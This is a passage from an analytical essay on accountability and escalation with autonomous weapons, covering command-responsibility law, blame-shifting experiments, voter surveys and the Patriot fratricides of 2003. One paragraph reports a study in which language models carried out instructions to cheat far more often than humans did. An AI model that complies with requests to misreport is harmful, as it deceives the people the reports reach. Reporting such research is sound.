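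The Yugoslav tribunal's statute used the phrase "had reason to know" where the Rome Statute uses "should have known". The Blaškić appeal judges held that, under this phrase, a superior was liable only if he had information available that would have put him on notice. Failing to seek out such information wasn't enough, and the judges rejected negligence as a basis for command responsibility. If a commander has a report on a weapon's error rate in his files but has never read it, the information was probably available to him even under the tribunal's test. If he never asked anyone to test the weapon, he may avoid liability under that test but could still be liable under the Rome Statute. The tribunal's test is a bad rule for weapons whose faults show up only in testing, because it protects commanders who don't ask for tests.

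But neither version solves the main difficulty, which is that command responsibility requires a crime by someone else. The trial judgment on the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, in a passage reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, refers to "a crime for which his subordinate is criminally responsible". A munition isn't a subordinate in this sense and can't commit a crime. If the operator who launched it reasonably believed it would hit only army lorries, he hasn't committed one either. Then there was no crime for the commander to prevent, however careless he was.

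The same would be true if a pilot made an honest mistake, so autonomous weapons didn't create this gap in the law. But they may well widen it, because a prosecutor who could ask what a pilot saw and why he fired would instead have to examine an earlier decision, made by someone who never saw the victims.

### One family, from the minister down

Suppose a defence minister approves a munition that finds and attacks army lorries. Tests show that its software wrongly marks 5 per cent of civilian vehicles as military. A commander orders a batch launched over a town, where the munitions will scan 60 civilian vehicles and attack every vehicle the software marks as military. One munition hits a van and kills a couple and their two children.

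The 5 per cent sounds small, but on average the munitions will attack three of the 60 civilian vehicles. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such attack is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

Matthias thought a statistic of this kind was no use in assigning responsibility, because it can't guarantee that a machine won't make an error. That seems to dismiss the statistic too quickly. The commander couldn't have known that the weapon would hit this van, but if he had done the calculation, he would have known that it would almost certainly hit some civilian's vehicle. We don't usually excuse a man who fires into a crowd just because he couldn't tell whom the bullet would hit.

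The table assumes that the family's lawyers can get hold of the evidence and that a court has jurisdiction over the people involved.

| Who | Liable for what | What someone would have to prove | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state | Breaking the laws of war | Its forces launched the weapon, and the attack broke a rule, such as the duty to take feasible precautions | Probably responsible |
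| The minister | Failing to prevent a subordinate's crime | The commander committed a crime, and the minister knew or consciously disregarded clear information about it | Probably not liable for the first attack |
| The commander | A war crime in ordering the launch | He intended an unlawful attack on civilians or knew that his order would have that result | Possible, but difficult |
| The operator | Carrying out that crime | The operator knew what the weapon would do in this town | Unlikely if nobody shared the test results |
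| The manufacturer's staff | Helping to commit a crime | Someone else committed a crime, and they knew that their work assisted it | Unlikely if they disclosed the error rate |

The commander's lawyer would argue that he aimed at lorries and that hitting the van was the machine's mistake. The prosecutor's best answer is to treat the launch itself as the crime. If the commander knew the error rate and the traffic, he knew that the munitions couldn't reliably tell lorries from family vans in that town, so he ordered an indiscriminate attack. UN investigators took a somewhat similar approach to the Minab school when they considered whether the failure to verify the target was a war crime.

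The Blaškić judgment requires a substantial likelihood that a *crime* will occur. A 95 per cent chance would surely be substantial, but wrongly identifying a van isn't a crime by itself. The prosecutor must first convince the court that the attack was unlawful, then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the commander understood the facts that made it so. If he had heard only that the weapon was "95 per cent accurate", he could plausibly say that he expected 5 per cent of its strikes to go wrong. He couldn't have worked out the 95 per cent chance of a mistake without knowing how many army lorries were in the town.

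The minister is further removed from the attack, since he knew the error rate but perhaps not the town, and approving a weapon isn't the same as ordering an attack with it. The case against him would be stronger if he had approved it for use in towns after reading an estimate of the civilian deaths, and stronger still if he had received a report on the dead family and let the attacks continue. If the commander's orders were criminal, that report would have given the minister clear information about them, and doing nothing could make him liable as a superior. A conviction may therefore be much more likely in the second family's case than in the first's.

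The army could still discipline people without a conviction. Additional Protocol I refers to "penal or disciplinary responsibility" for superiors, and national military law may punish carelessness that falls short of a war crime. But a reprimand would come from the same organisation that bought the weapon, and the victims' families might never hear about it.

### A ban, or a bill for the state

Human Rights Watch, an international campaign group, treats cases like this as a reason to prohibit the weapons. Its report *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, argues that prosecutors would rarely be able to convict commanders and that victims would struggle to sue the military or the manufacturer. Schieman lists the report among the works that have made the responsibility gap a common topic in the debate, but grants that people who release lethal robots into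 the world are, in an obvious sense, responsible for what the robots do.

The hypothetical shows that the legal obstacles are real, but they don't clearly support a ban. The family would face much the same obstacles if a tired pilot had mistaken the van for an army lorry, and nobody proposes banning pilots. States could also change the criminal law to punish recklessness with any weapon. And if Simpson and Müller's conditions were met, a ban would make blame easier to assign but lead to more deaths. Sparrow reasonably responds to the comparison with pilots that every war has accidents for which nobody can be held responsible, but we shouldn't adopt a weapon that typically produces them. Whether autonomous weapons would do so depends on how armies use them. The munition in the town would regularly cause such accidents, while a radar-hunting weapon over open sea might never cause one.

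The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes a different remedy, "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation. As Nayak and colleagues summarise her argument, harm from autonomous weapons calls for a system of state responsibility because no individual acts with the intent that a crime requires. The state would pay even if no individual was proven guilty. In the hypothetical, relatives would need to show that the munition belonged to the state and killed the family, which is much easier than proving what a commander understood about error rates.

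States have sometimes paid compensation when they could have denied responsibility. Leveringhaus cites Robert Bales, an American staff sergeant who left his base in Afghanistan without permission and went on a shooting rampage. Prosecutors charged him with murdering seventeen civilians, and the United States also compensated victims, although he had acted outside the chain of command. The case suggests that compensation needn't replace prosecution. But the payment was voluntary, and a government can stop making voluntary payments if claims increase.

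Nayak and colleagues have drafted treaty language along these lines for cyber weapons. A state would be responsible for harm that an autonomous system causes within the limits of its authorisation, whether or not a person chose the target. It could avoid responsibility only by showing both that it had kept a high standard of human control and that the system had acted outside its programmed limits. This would cover the van, because the munition was programmed to attack anything that matched. But it could exclude a bizarre malfunction in a well-supervised weapon, where victims are least likely to find an individual to blame.

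A duty to pay compensation can also encourage armies to choose weapons that kill more civilians. Suppose an army can attack a depot with artillery that will lawfully kill 20 civilians, or with an autonomous weapon that will kill 10. If it owes compensation only for deaths caused by autonomous weapons, it has a financial reason to choose the artillery. Making states pay for civilian deaths from every weapon would solve this, but states that fight often would be especially reluctant to agree.

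The other objection is that a rich government may treat compensation as one more cost of the war. Relatives would get money, which matters a lot to people who have lost a home or a wage earner, but they might not be told why the van was hit. Taxpayers would fund the payment, and the minister who approved the weapon would lose nothing unless voters or the legislature connected the deaths with his approval.

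## Do political leaders escape blame, and does that make force easier to use?

A minister may lose office over a civilian death without having broken any law, or stay in office even after the government has admitted a wrongful killing and paid the family. A civilian death may lead to lost votes, a forced resignation, or a long inquiry that keeps publishing embarrassing emails, and none of these requires proof of intent. But voters have to hear about the deaths, connect them with a decision the minister made, and care enough to act on them in an election that is mostly about other issues. A minister can escape blame by preventing any one of these.

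Critics think autonomous weapons would let political leaders escape blame for deaths that result from their decisions. A 2012 Nextgov commentary, *When the U.S. shoots a human should pull the trigger*, called the weapons "the ultimate example of elites insulating themselves from accountability". Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, worries in the Future of Life Institute's *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?* that states could blame a malfunction instead of taking responsibility for their decisions, including decisions to intervene abroad. Santos (2015) adds that phrases such as "system error" tend to cut off discussion.

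These predictions are about how people respond to an excuse, so experiments can test at least part of them. The useful comparison is between blaming an autonomous weapon and using the excuses leaders already have. The Pentagon's plan to hold its report on the Minab school until after the November elections, for example, required no advanced technology.

### Blaming the machine in a laboratory

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports an experiment with 149 people at a German university. Each participant solved ten visual puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would count. About half could delegate to another participant, and the rest to an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The computer then drew one answer at random. If that answer was wrong, a third person missed out on a bonus.

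That third person could raise or cut the first person's pay by up to 40 units, worth €4, and had to say in advance what they would do in each case. The table shows the average change in pay.

| Situation | Own work | Delegate's work | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure, human delegate available | +7.29 | +8.26 | 0.97 |
| Failure, machine delegate available | +8.53 | +12.96 | 4.43 |
| Success, human delegate available | +20.28 | +20.94 | 0.66 |
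| Success, machine delegate available | +23.78 | +27.00 | 3.22 |

Even failures earned a small reward on average, so "punishment" here means a smaller reward. People whose machine failed received more than people who failed on their own, and chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 4 per cent of the time. People whose human delegate failed gained almost nothing. Feier and his colleagues conclude that decision-makers can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to people.

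The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The team tested each group separately but did not test whether the groups differed. The gain from delegating a failure was 4.43 units with a machine and 0.97 with a person, a gap of 3.46 units or about 35 cents. The published test results imply that the standard error of that gap (the typical size of chance variation) is about 2.7 units, so a gap this large would turn up roughly one time in five even if people treated the two kinds of delegate alike. Participants also gave an extra 3.22 units when the machine succeeded. That difference could be chance too, but participants may have been approving of the use of the machine rather than excusing its failures.

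The participants did not exploit the excuse either. When the delegate was a machine, 56 per cent delegated, compared with 46 per cent when it was a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who delegated were mainly people who thought they had done badly on the puzzles. A government has staff who manage its public image, so it might be quicker than the participants to notice an advantage, if there is one.

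Other experiments have had mixed results. Feier and colleagues cite work by Yochanan Bigman and others suggesting that people are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates by race or sex than when a person does. Daniel Shank and others found that people are blamed less for wrongdoing when they supervise an AI than when they work without one. But Strobel and Kirchkamp found no significant difference in how responsible or guilty people felt when they shared a decision with a machine rather than another person.

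Politics differs from the German experiment in important ways. The participants who set the pay judged four simple cases laid out for them in advance, had a few euros at stake, and could act at no cost to themselves. Voters usually have to piece together what happened while newspapers and opposition parties compete to tell them whom to blame. A minister also can't fly the aircraft himself, so what matters to him is whether blaming a machine works better than blaming people, and the experiment is weakest on that comparison.

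Blaming other people often works. Urs Fischbacher and others have shown experimentally that delegating a decision to another person can shift the blame for it, and in a later experiment this held even when the delegate had almost no power. A minister whose pilots bomb the wrong house can already blame the pilots. If he replaces them with software, he can blame the software instead, but nobody has shown that this would work better.

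The excuse has also failed in public. In an earlier version of their paper, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) describe how Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system when its fares jumped after its main German competitor, Air Berlin, went bankrupt in 2017. This did little to calm people, and Germany's competition authority opened an investigation. The authority's president remarked that companies can't hide behind algorithms. This is only one case, but customers seem to have understood that somebody at Lufthansa had chosen the system and that the airline was keeping the extra money.

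People may also turn their anger on others who had nothing to do with the harm. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, some residents attacked other self-driving cars and harassed their passengers. The philosopher John Danaher had predicted something like this, arguing that people who see harm want to punish a culprit but can't find a suitable one when a machine caused it. If he is right, a minister can't rely on public anger fading just because software chose the target, and may want to make sure that somebody else takes the blame.

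### The person nearest the machine

The operator is the person most likely to take the blame. The American researcher Madeleine Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it. The phrase refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She and Tim Hwang have written about aviation, where people still tend to hold pilots responsible although pilots have lost much of their control over the aircraft. Blaming the pilot protects the people who designed and bought the system.

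Suppose a sergeant supervises twelve armed drones, each of which proposes a target every two minutes. She has ten seconds to approve or reject each target. The ministry can truthfully say that a human checked every attack. If one of the drones hits a school bus, the log will record that she approved the attack, but probably not who decided that one sergeant could supervise twelve drones.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, makes the sergeant's position worse. Feier and colleagues cite research on emergency evacuations in which people trusted robots too much even when their own safety seemed to be at stake. To use invented numbers, suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets and 50 are mistakes. If the sergeant catches one mistake in five, she prevents ten wrongful attacks and approves 40. She has made the system a little safer, but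 she is on record as having approved those 40 attacks. The Israeli officers who spent about 20 seconds on each name on the Lavender list were probably in much the same position.

The public doesn't seem to blame operators as heavily as this picture suggests. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans. The experiments varied how much a drone did by itself and asked how much blame its operator deserved for a mistake that killed civilians. Respondents blamed the operator less when the drone was more autonomous.

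That is evidence against the crumple zone, but it doesn't refute it, because Elish's complaint is that blame is out of proportion to control. If software takes 90 per cent of the decisions away from the operator and her blame falls by only a third, she is still blamed for far more than she controls. The mismatch should also be worst when a system is mostly automatic but keeps a person in it as a formality. With a fully autonomous weapon, there may be no operator to blame. Members of the public also don't decide whom the army disciplines, and an internal inquiry that has the sergeant's log may well be harsher on her than a survey respondent would be.

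The experiment also doesn't show where the missing blame goes. Respondents might shift it to the commander and the minister, shift it to the manufacturer, or decide that the deaths were an accident. Critics of autonomous weapons have most reason to worry if respondents see the deaths as an accident, and a minister has reason to worry if the blame moves up the chain of command. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by asking respondents to judge the minister, the commander, the operator and the manufacturer in the same case, and then asking whether they would still vote for the minister.

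### What voters mind about

Even if people find it hard to hold anyone responsible for what autonomous weapons do, they may not think worse of a government for using them. The best evidence comes from *Algorithmic Aversion?*, by the Czech researcher Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues. In June 2022, it presented 999 Americans with a fictional UN-mandated operation against the armed group Boko Haram in Nigeria. A commander could attack a suspected training camp in a village with either a remote-controlled or an autonomous drone. Only 7 per cent of those told nothing about the risk of error preferred the autonomous one.

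Participants' preferences changed quickly when they heard how often each drone mistook civilians for insurgents. If the risks were equal, the odds of preferring the autonomous drone about doubled. If the remote-controlled drone made slightly more mistakes, the odds rose roughly a further tenfold. A tenfold rise in the odds would, for example, take support from 13 per cent to about 60 per cent.

Some participants were also told that officers in the chain of command would answer for any unlawful killing, but this didn't make them significantly more willing to use the autonomous drone. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57 per cent thought that an autonomous drone would make it harder to assign legal accountability for civilian deaths, and 55 per cent thought the same about moral responsibility. But people who thought so were no less likely to support using it. They may have assumed that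 someone would eventually be held responsible anyway, or that nobody ever is.

So a responsibility gap probably wouldn't lose a government many votes before a strike, and a persuasive claim that the weapon makes fewer mistakes could win it quite a few. Voters might react differently after a disaster. The minister would have chosen a weapon that most people distrust, and research cited by Rosendorf's team suggests that people forgive human errors more readily than machine errors. If the minister blamed the software, voters could ask why he bought it. Respondents to the survey said which drone they preferred before a strike, not whom they blamed after one, so the results can't show which reaction would prevail.

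Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises a later experiment, by some of the same researchers, in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about targeting errors affected opinion in much the same way in all four countries, although Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. But similar opinions needn't have similar political consequences, because a Chinese leader doesn't face voters in the way a German one does.

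Lushenko, in *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022), argues that Americans' judgments of a strike also depend partly on whether a government uses drones tactically or strategically, and on whether one country or several impose the constraints that protect civilians. The operation in Nigeria had a UN mandate, which may have made respondents more comfortable with it than they would be with one government's secret campaign. A leader who wants to avoid blame might therefore gain more from finding allies than from buying autonomous weapons.

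### Asking for a result without asking how

Whether or not other people excuse a leader, he may find it easier to excuse himself. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with a dice game in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants watched ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could cheat by reporting higher numbers. Everyone saw the same rolls, which totalled 35, so an honest player earned 35 cents and one who reported a six every time earned 60.

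Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others used one of three methods to tell a simple program how to report them. In the first, the participant wrote down what to report for each possible roll, which meant spelling out any lie. In the second, the participant chose one of three sets of examples for the program to learn from. In the third, the participant turned a dial with seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", and the program worked out what to report.

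| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | about 95% |
| By writing a rule for each roll | about 75% |
| By choosing examples to learn from | about 50% |
| By setting a goal on the dial | about 15% |

These figures come from two studies, with 597 and 801 participants, and were nearly the same in both. In the second study, participants could choose whether to use the program, and about half did.

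The drop from 95 to 15 per cent probably exaggerates the fall in honesty, because the team counted only one of the dial's seven settings as honest. Someone who turned the dial at random would have looked honest 14 per cent of the time, about as often as the participants did. But the main findings held when the team measured the size of the overstatement instead, and when it changed the dial's labels, so the fall seems real.

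The experiment suggests that people ask for worse things when they don't have to name them, and its dial marked "profit" is a fairly good model of how governments use force. The invented ministers who wanted supplies cut before winter set a goal and a deadline, and never had to say that a looser firing threshold would hit dozens more civilian lorries. If one of them had had to write "accept three civilian lorries for each extra military one", he might have balked.

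Ministers could always give vague orders to generals, though, and comparing machines with human agents makes the risk look smaller. In another study, 390 participants wrote ordinary English instructions for a human agent and for a language model, and they didn't ask the machine for significantly more cheating. In a version about declaring income for tax, they intended human agents to declare 85 per cent of it and machines 83 per cent, a small but statistically significant gap. Vague interfaces seem to be the main thing encouraging people to ask for dishonesty, and a government could insist on precise ones.

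The agents' behaviour differed much more than the instructions did. People carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat completely, although refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 60 per cent in the tax game and 95 per cent in the dice game. The same requests would therefore produce between one and a half and four times as many complete frauds with machines as with people. The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced them, so the exact rates are out of date. But a munition that compares shapes with a target profile can't refuse instructions at all.

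Soldiers may refuse less often than people in an online game, because a pilot who won't fly can face a court martial, while a participant who wouldn't cheat lost only a few cents. Still, the experiment lends some support to the worry that a leader with autonomous weapons would meet less resistance than his predecessors, even if his intentions were no worse than theirs.

Explicit prohibitions reduced cheating, and specific ones worked best. Telling models that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity usually had little effect, but they cheated much less when their instructions ended by saying they were "not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". By analogy, a rule against attacking any building on a list of schools may well work better than a general instruction to respect the laws of war, provided the list is up to date.

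Köbis and colleagues also point out that delegating to machines may leave more evidence. A minister can hint at what he wants from a general without leaving a record, but somebody has to enter a firing threshold into a computer. Autonomous weapons could therefore make a leader's choices easier to trace than human soldiers do, if the government keeps the settings and an inquiry can demand them. This may be optimistic, since the same government would decide whether to classify them.

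Delegating to machines can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game where members of a group must contribute enough to avoid a loss they would all share. That shared loss may explain the difference from the dice game, where a cheat risked nothing. A minister who orders drone attacks abroad is usually more like the dice player, because the people attacked are not part of his group and don't vote in his country's elections.

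### When fewer soldiers are at risk

A leader who expects less blame may use force more often, but a leader who expects fewer dead soldiers has a more obvious reason to. Suppose he orders an operation only if its political benefit is greater than

a × own soldiers killed + b × civilians killed + other costs

where a is the political cost of one dead soldier and b the cost of one dead foreign civilian. In an invented case, the benefit is 100, and he expects to lose 10 soldiers at a cost of 8 each and to kill 30 civilians at a cost of 1 each. Ignoring other costs, the total is 110, so he stays at home. If machines cut the expected loss to 2 soldiers, the total falls to 46 and he attacks, even though voters blame him for civilian deaths exactly as much as before. If they also halve the blame, it falls to 31, but by then he has already decided.

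In this example, the safety of the leader's own soldiers matters more than any chance to blame the software. The same will be true wherever voters care much more about their own troops than about foreign civilians. The extra operations would also tend to be ones whose benefits were previously too small to justify risking soldiers.

A remotely piloted drone already keeps its pilot out of danger, so where one can do the job, an autonomous weapon does little more to protect a government's own forces. It matters mainly when jamming would stop a piloted drone and force the government to send people in, or when the government has too few pilots for the number of attacks it wants. Much of what critics fear from autonomous weapons on this point may therefore have already happened with remotely piloted drones.

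Evidence about piloted drones is therefore useful, though most of it concerns public opinion. *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that scholars had often claimed, without testing it, that remote warfare lowers the psychological barriers to killing and raises support for it. Other studies better test whether drones in general raise support for force. In one, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2016) gave Americans seven scenarios and let them choose a drone strike, a strike by manned aircraft, either kind, or none. The no-strike option matters because choosing a drone adds an attack only if the person would otherwise have chosen no strike. The answers were more nuanced than earlier polls had implied.

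*Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, a book of survey experiments on Americans co-written by the political scientist James Igoe Walsh, also finds "important but nuanced effects". In earlier work, from 2015, Walsh found that support for using force with robots rose when it prevented American casualties and fell when more civilians died. This fits the formula with both a and b above zero. A government therefore can't count on support for a campaign that keeps its troops safe but visibly kills many civilians.

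Leaders don't simply follow polls, so it would help to compare what states did before and after they acquired armed drones. But a government that expects to fight is more likely to buy drones, so if it later goes to war, the drones may not be the cause. It would be fairer to compare it with a similar state that faced the same threat but couldn't buy drones, but few pairs of states are that similar. Even a good study of drone-owning states would reveal little about autonomous weapons, because strike records seldom show whether a person or a machine selected the target. Researchers have used war games to study the separate question of what leaders do after an enemy shoots down a drone.

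### How much extra force would cancel the benefit

The break-even rule shows how large the effect on leaders would have to be. Suppose that lower risk leads a government to launch 20 per cent more operations, and cheap weapons lead its commanders to carry out 50 per cent more attacks in each. The number of attacks then grows by a factor of 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8. Just to keep total civilian deaths where they were, the weapon has to cut deaths per attack by

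1 − 1/1.8 ≈ 44 per cent

Neither increase looks large by itself, and a minister who saw only the first might think that a weapon 30 per cent safer for civilians would more than offset it.

Defenders of autonomous weapons could fairly object that soldiers' lives count too. In a hypothetical war that kills 100 of the attacker's soldiers, 400 of the defender's and 500 civilians, replacing all soldiers on both sides with machines would cut deaths from 1,000 to 500 if civilian deaths stayed the same. Wars would then have to become more than twice as frequent for total deaths to rise, which seems unlikely. But if only the attacker has the machines, each war still kills 900 people, and an 11 per cent rise in the number of wars cancels the reduction. In either case, any rise in the number of wars increases civilian deaths. The argument from soldiers' lives is therefore weakest when a powerful state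 attacks a poorly armed one, which is also when its leaders would have least to fear.

### Two replies to the critics

The first reply is that people who kill civilians with ordinary weapons already mostly go unpunished. In the formula, b is close to zero before anyone buys an autonomous weapon, so a new excuse can't lower it much. A good deal of evidence supports this reply. In Sudan, for instance, there is little sign that the commanders on either side have suffered politically for their drone strikes.

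But blame can lead to reform even when nobody goes to prison or loses an election. The Kabul strike led the Biden administration to build up its civilian-harm teams, a change that reached well beyond the people who had made the mistake. If everyone agrees that the software failed, however, the obvious remedy is to fix it. Palantir's new checks on old intelligence are a sensible response to Minab, but they don't address why American leaders wanted so many targets hit in one day. Blaming the software can draw an inquiry away from leaders' decisions, even if the public still blames the leaders.

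The second reply is that fear of losing soldiers also stops leaders from using force to protect people. A government might refuse to defend a town from a massacre because voters wouldn't accept the deaths of twenty soldiers to save foreigners. Body armour also reduces military deaths, and nobody suggests taking it away to make politicians think harder about war. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department study centre in Hawaii, makes a related point about commanders. A commander who rejects a more precise, tightly constrained AI system in favour of a less discriminating human process "does not preserve moral innocence by abstention", because he accepts harm he could have avoided.

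Body armour leaves soldiers in considerable danger, so it removes much less of the restraint than a machine could. The rescue argument is harder to answer, because the break-even rule counts the civilians an operation kills but not those it saves. Suppose lower risk to soldiers leads to ten extra operations that kill 50 civilians each, or 500 in all. If one of them prevents a massacre of 600, the ten together save a net 100 lives, but if none does, the result is 500 more civilian deaths.

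Whether autonomous weapons protect civilians or shift responsibility away from leaders depends more on the leader than on the weapon. By putting fewer soldiers at risk, these weapons make it easier to order operations that weren't worth a soldier's life. Those include rescues of strangers, which often win a government few votes, and strikes meant to look tough before an election. A leader who would have sent soldiers to stop a massacre anyway gains only their safety, but one held back only by fear of military deaths gains much more freedom to use force and is the most likely to need an excuse afterwards.

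## How can errors and unanticipated actions widen a conflict?

A leader can also end up in a bigger war than he chose. Suppose two states are quarrelling over a strait, and one sends armed autonomous drones to patrol it, programmed to destroy any missile radar that locks on to them. Neither government wants a battle. A drone then destroys a coastal radar and kills its crew of four, and the other government has a few minutes to decide whether this was a mistake, a warning or the start of an invasion.

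The Pentagon uses the term "unintended engagement" for an attack on something the weapon's operators didn't mean to target. Paul Scharre, an American analyst who helped shape Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, warns that such attacks could kill civilians or friendly troops, or unintentionally escalate a crisis (*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Center for a New American Security, 2016).

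Escalation usually takes several steps. A weapon makes an attack that its owner didn't intend, the other side believes the attack was deliberate, it hits back, and leaders fail to explain or stop the exchange before it grows. The chance of the whole sequence is

P(wider conflict) = P(unintended attack) × P(other side thinks it deliberate) × P(it hits back) × P(nobody stops the exchange)

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. With invented values of 0.6, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the result is about 2 per cent. If the exchange moves so fast that leaders fail to stop it four times in five, the result rises to about 7 per cent, although the weapons are no less accurate than before. The formula leaves out governments that hit back even though they know the attack was a mistake, perhaps because their voters are furious.

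Evidence for one step in a sequence of events doesn't automatically support the rest, a point that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes about much larger disasters. Most of the evidence about automated weapons concerns the unintended attack, and there is far less about what happens afterward.

### How an unplanned attack can start

The drones over the strait could start a fight in at least five ways:

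- A faulty sensor reports a fishing boat's navigation radar as a missile radar.
- A drone correctly identifies a missile radar and destroys it, but the governments agreed a truce an hour ago and the drone is out of radio contact.
- The commander wanted the drones to defend themselves in a battle, but his order covered any radar that locked on to them, and the enemy crew was only running a drill.
- Somebody who wants a war puts a transmitter on a neutral ship and copies the signal of a missile radar.
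- The other side's drones have orders to attack anything that fires near them, so a single shot brings both fleets into the fight.

Only the faulty sensor case involves a malfunction. In the other cases the equipment works, so repairs and more accurate recognition wouldn't help much. In the truce case, the system works correctly in a situation nobody planned for, and in the drill case, it follows an order too literally.

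Scharre is especially worried about autonomous drones on patrol. The Harpy, an Israeli munition that hunts radars, can't come back once launched, so launching one is already a decision to use force. A reusable drone, however, can patrol before any fighting has begun. If it is allowed to choose and attack targets by itself, its owner may have handed it the decision to start hostilities. Scharre thinks an army might be tempted to allow this in a crisis, because no pilot is at risk and the drone could still defend itself if the enemy jammed its radio link.

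Deception and clashes between opposing systems are also hard to test for, because an army can rehearse only against its best guess at the enemy's software. If the other side can predict exactly what makes a drone fire, it can avoid setting it off by accident, but it can also trick the drone.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American air defence system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it destroyed two aircraft on its own side.

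On the night of 22–23 March, a British Tornado was flying back to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The electronic system that should have identified the aircraft as friendly didn't work. The battery's crew, who had to approve any shot, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. The Register (2004) reports a British finding that the American troops were inexperienced, relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them identify the aircraft. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a partial picture of the airspace.

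About a day later, according to Scharre, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it, though nobody died. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, says the battery was believed to be an enemy one. A mistaken threat had quickly led one force to attack another on the same side.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before anything fired. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who has worked on air defence systems for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* how this went wrong on 2 April. A Patriot reported an incoming ballistic missile that didn't exist, probably because of radar interference. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the crews to prepare, but the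 batteries were in automatic mode, so any launcher that was ready would fire at the reported missile without a further order. One launcher fired, and its interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Scharre says that investigators still couldn't explain why the interceptor had homed in on the aircraft.

White died because of a false alarm and an order carried out too literally. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

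Patriot batteries fired on 11 targets in that campaign, nine of them Iraqi missiles, so 18 per cent of the engagements were against friendly aircraft. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called that rate unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and there were about 60 batteries. If every battery had tracked every flight, there would have been

41,000 × 60 = 2.46 million

chances to make a mistake, and two shootdowns would be about one in 1.2 million. No battery saw every flight, so the true rate was higher, but the Defense Science Board also puts the number of possible observations in the millions.

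A tiny error rate produced a terrible record because there were so few enemy missiles to shoot at, as with a few military trucks in heavy civilian traffic. The problem is worse in a crisis before a war. If nobody has attacked yet, every shot an air defence system fires at a supposed attacker is a mistake, however good its software is.

The Patriot cases are good evidence that a highly automated system can carry out attacks nobody wanted, even with trained people in charge. We can learn much less from them about escalation, because Britain had no reason to think its ally had attacked it on purpose, and the two governments could talk freely. A hostile government that lost an aircraft and its crew might have been far more suspicious.

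### One fault in a thousand weapons

The number of mistakes an army expects also hides how they arrive. Suppose it carries out 1,000 attacks, and each has a 0.001 chance of hitting the wrong target. It should expect

1,000 × 0.001 = 1

wrongful attack. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

Now suppose that the weapons share software with a 0.001 chance of containing a fault, and that the fault would make all 1,000 attacks go wrong. The expected number of attacks that go wrong is still 1, but either none will or all 1,000 will.

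| | Independent errors | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of wrongful attacks | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance of ten or more | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all 1,000 go wrong | Practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |

Whether independent errors or a shared fault is more likely to start a war depends on how the enemy reacts. If the enemy retaliates after any wrongful attack, independent errors are much more dangerous, because at least one will probably occur. If it forgives a few mistakes but treats ten as an offensive, the shared fault is about 9,000 times as likely to start a war. It is also harder to convince anyone that 1,000 simultaneous attacks were an accident.

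Scharre's argument about operational risk rests largely on such shared faults, because thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment. In one of his examples, eight American F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific crossed the international date line, and all their onboard computer systems shut down. Testing hadn't revealed the problem, although the date line's location was well known.

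Soldiers' errors aren't fully independent either. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot operators had been trained to trust the software, so many crews might well have accepted the same false report. Still, one crew could have hesitated, and others could have learned from the first disaster.

An army could reduce the danger by using a few weapons first and checking what they hit. If a fault affects every attack, using ten weapons first instead of launching all 1,000 would limit the wrongful attacks to ten. But this works only if the fault shows up early, somebody can see the results, and the army is willing to wait. Armies that want to overwhelm an enemy's defences have a reason not to wait, because they need to launch the whole swarm at once.

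### Too little time to stop

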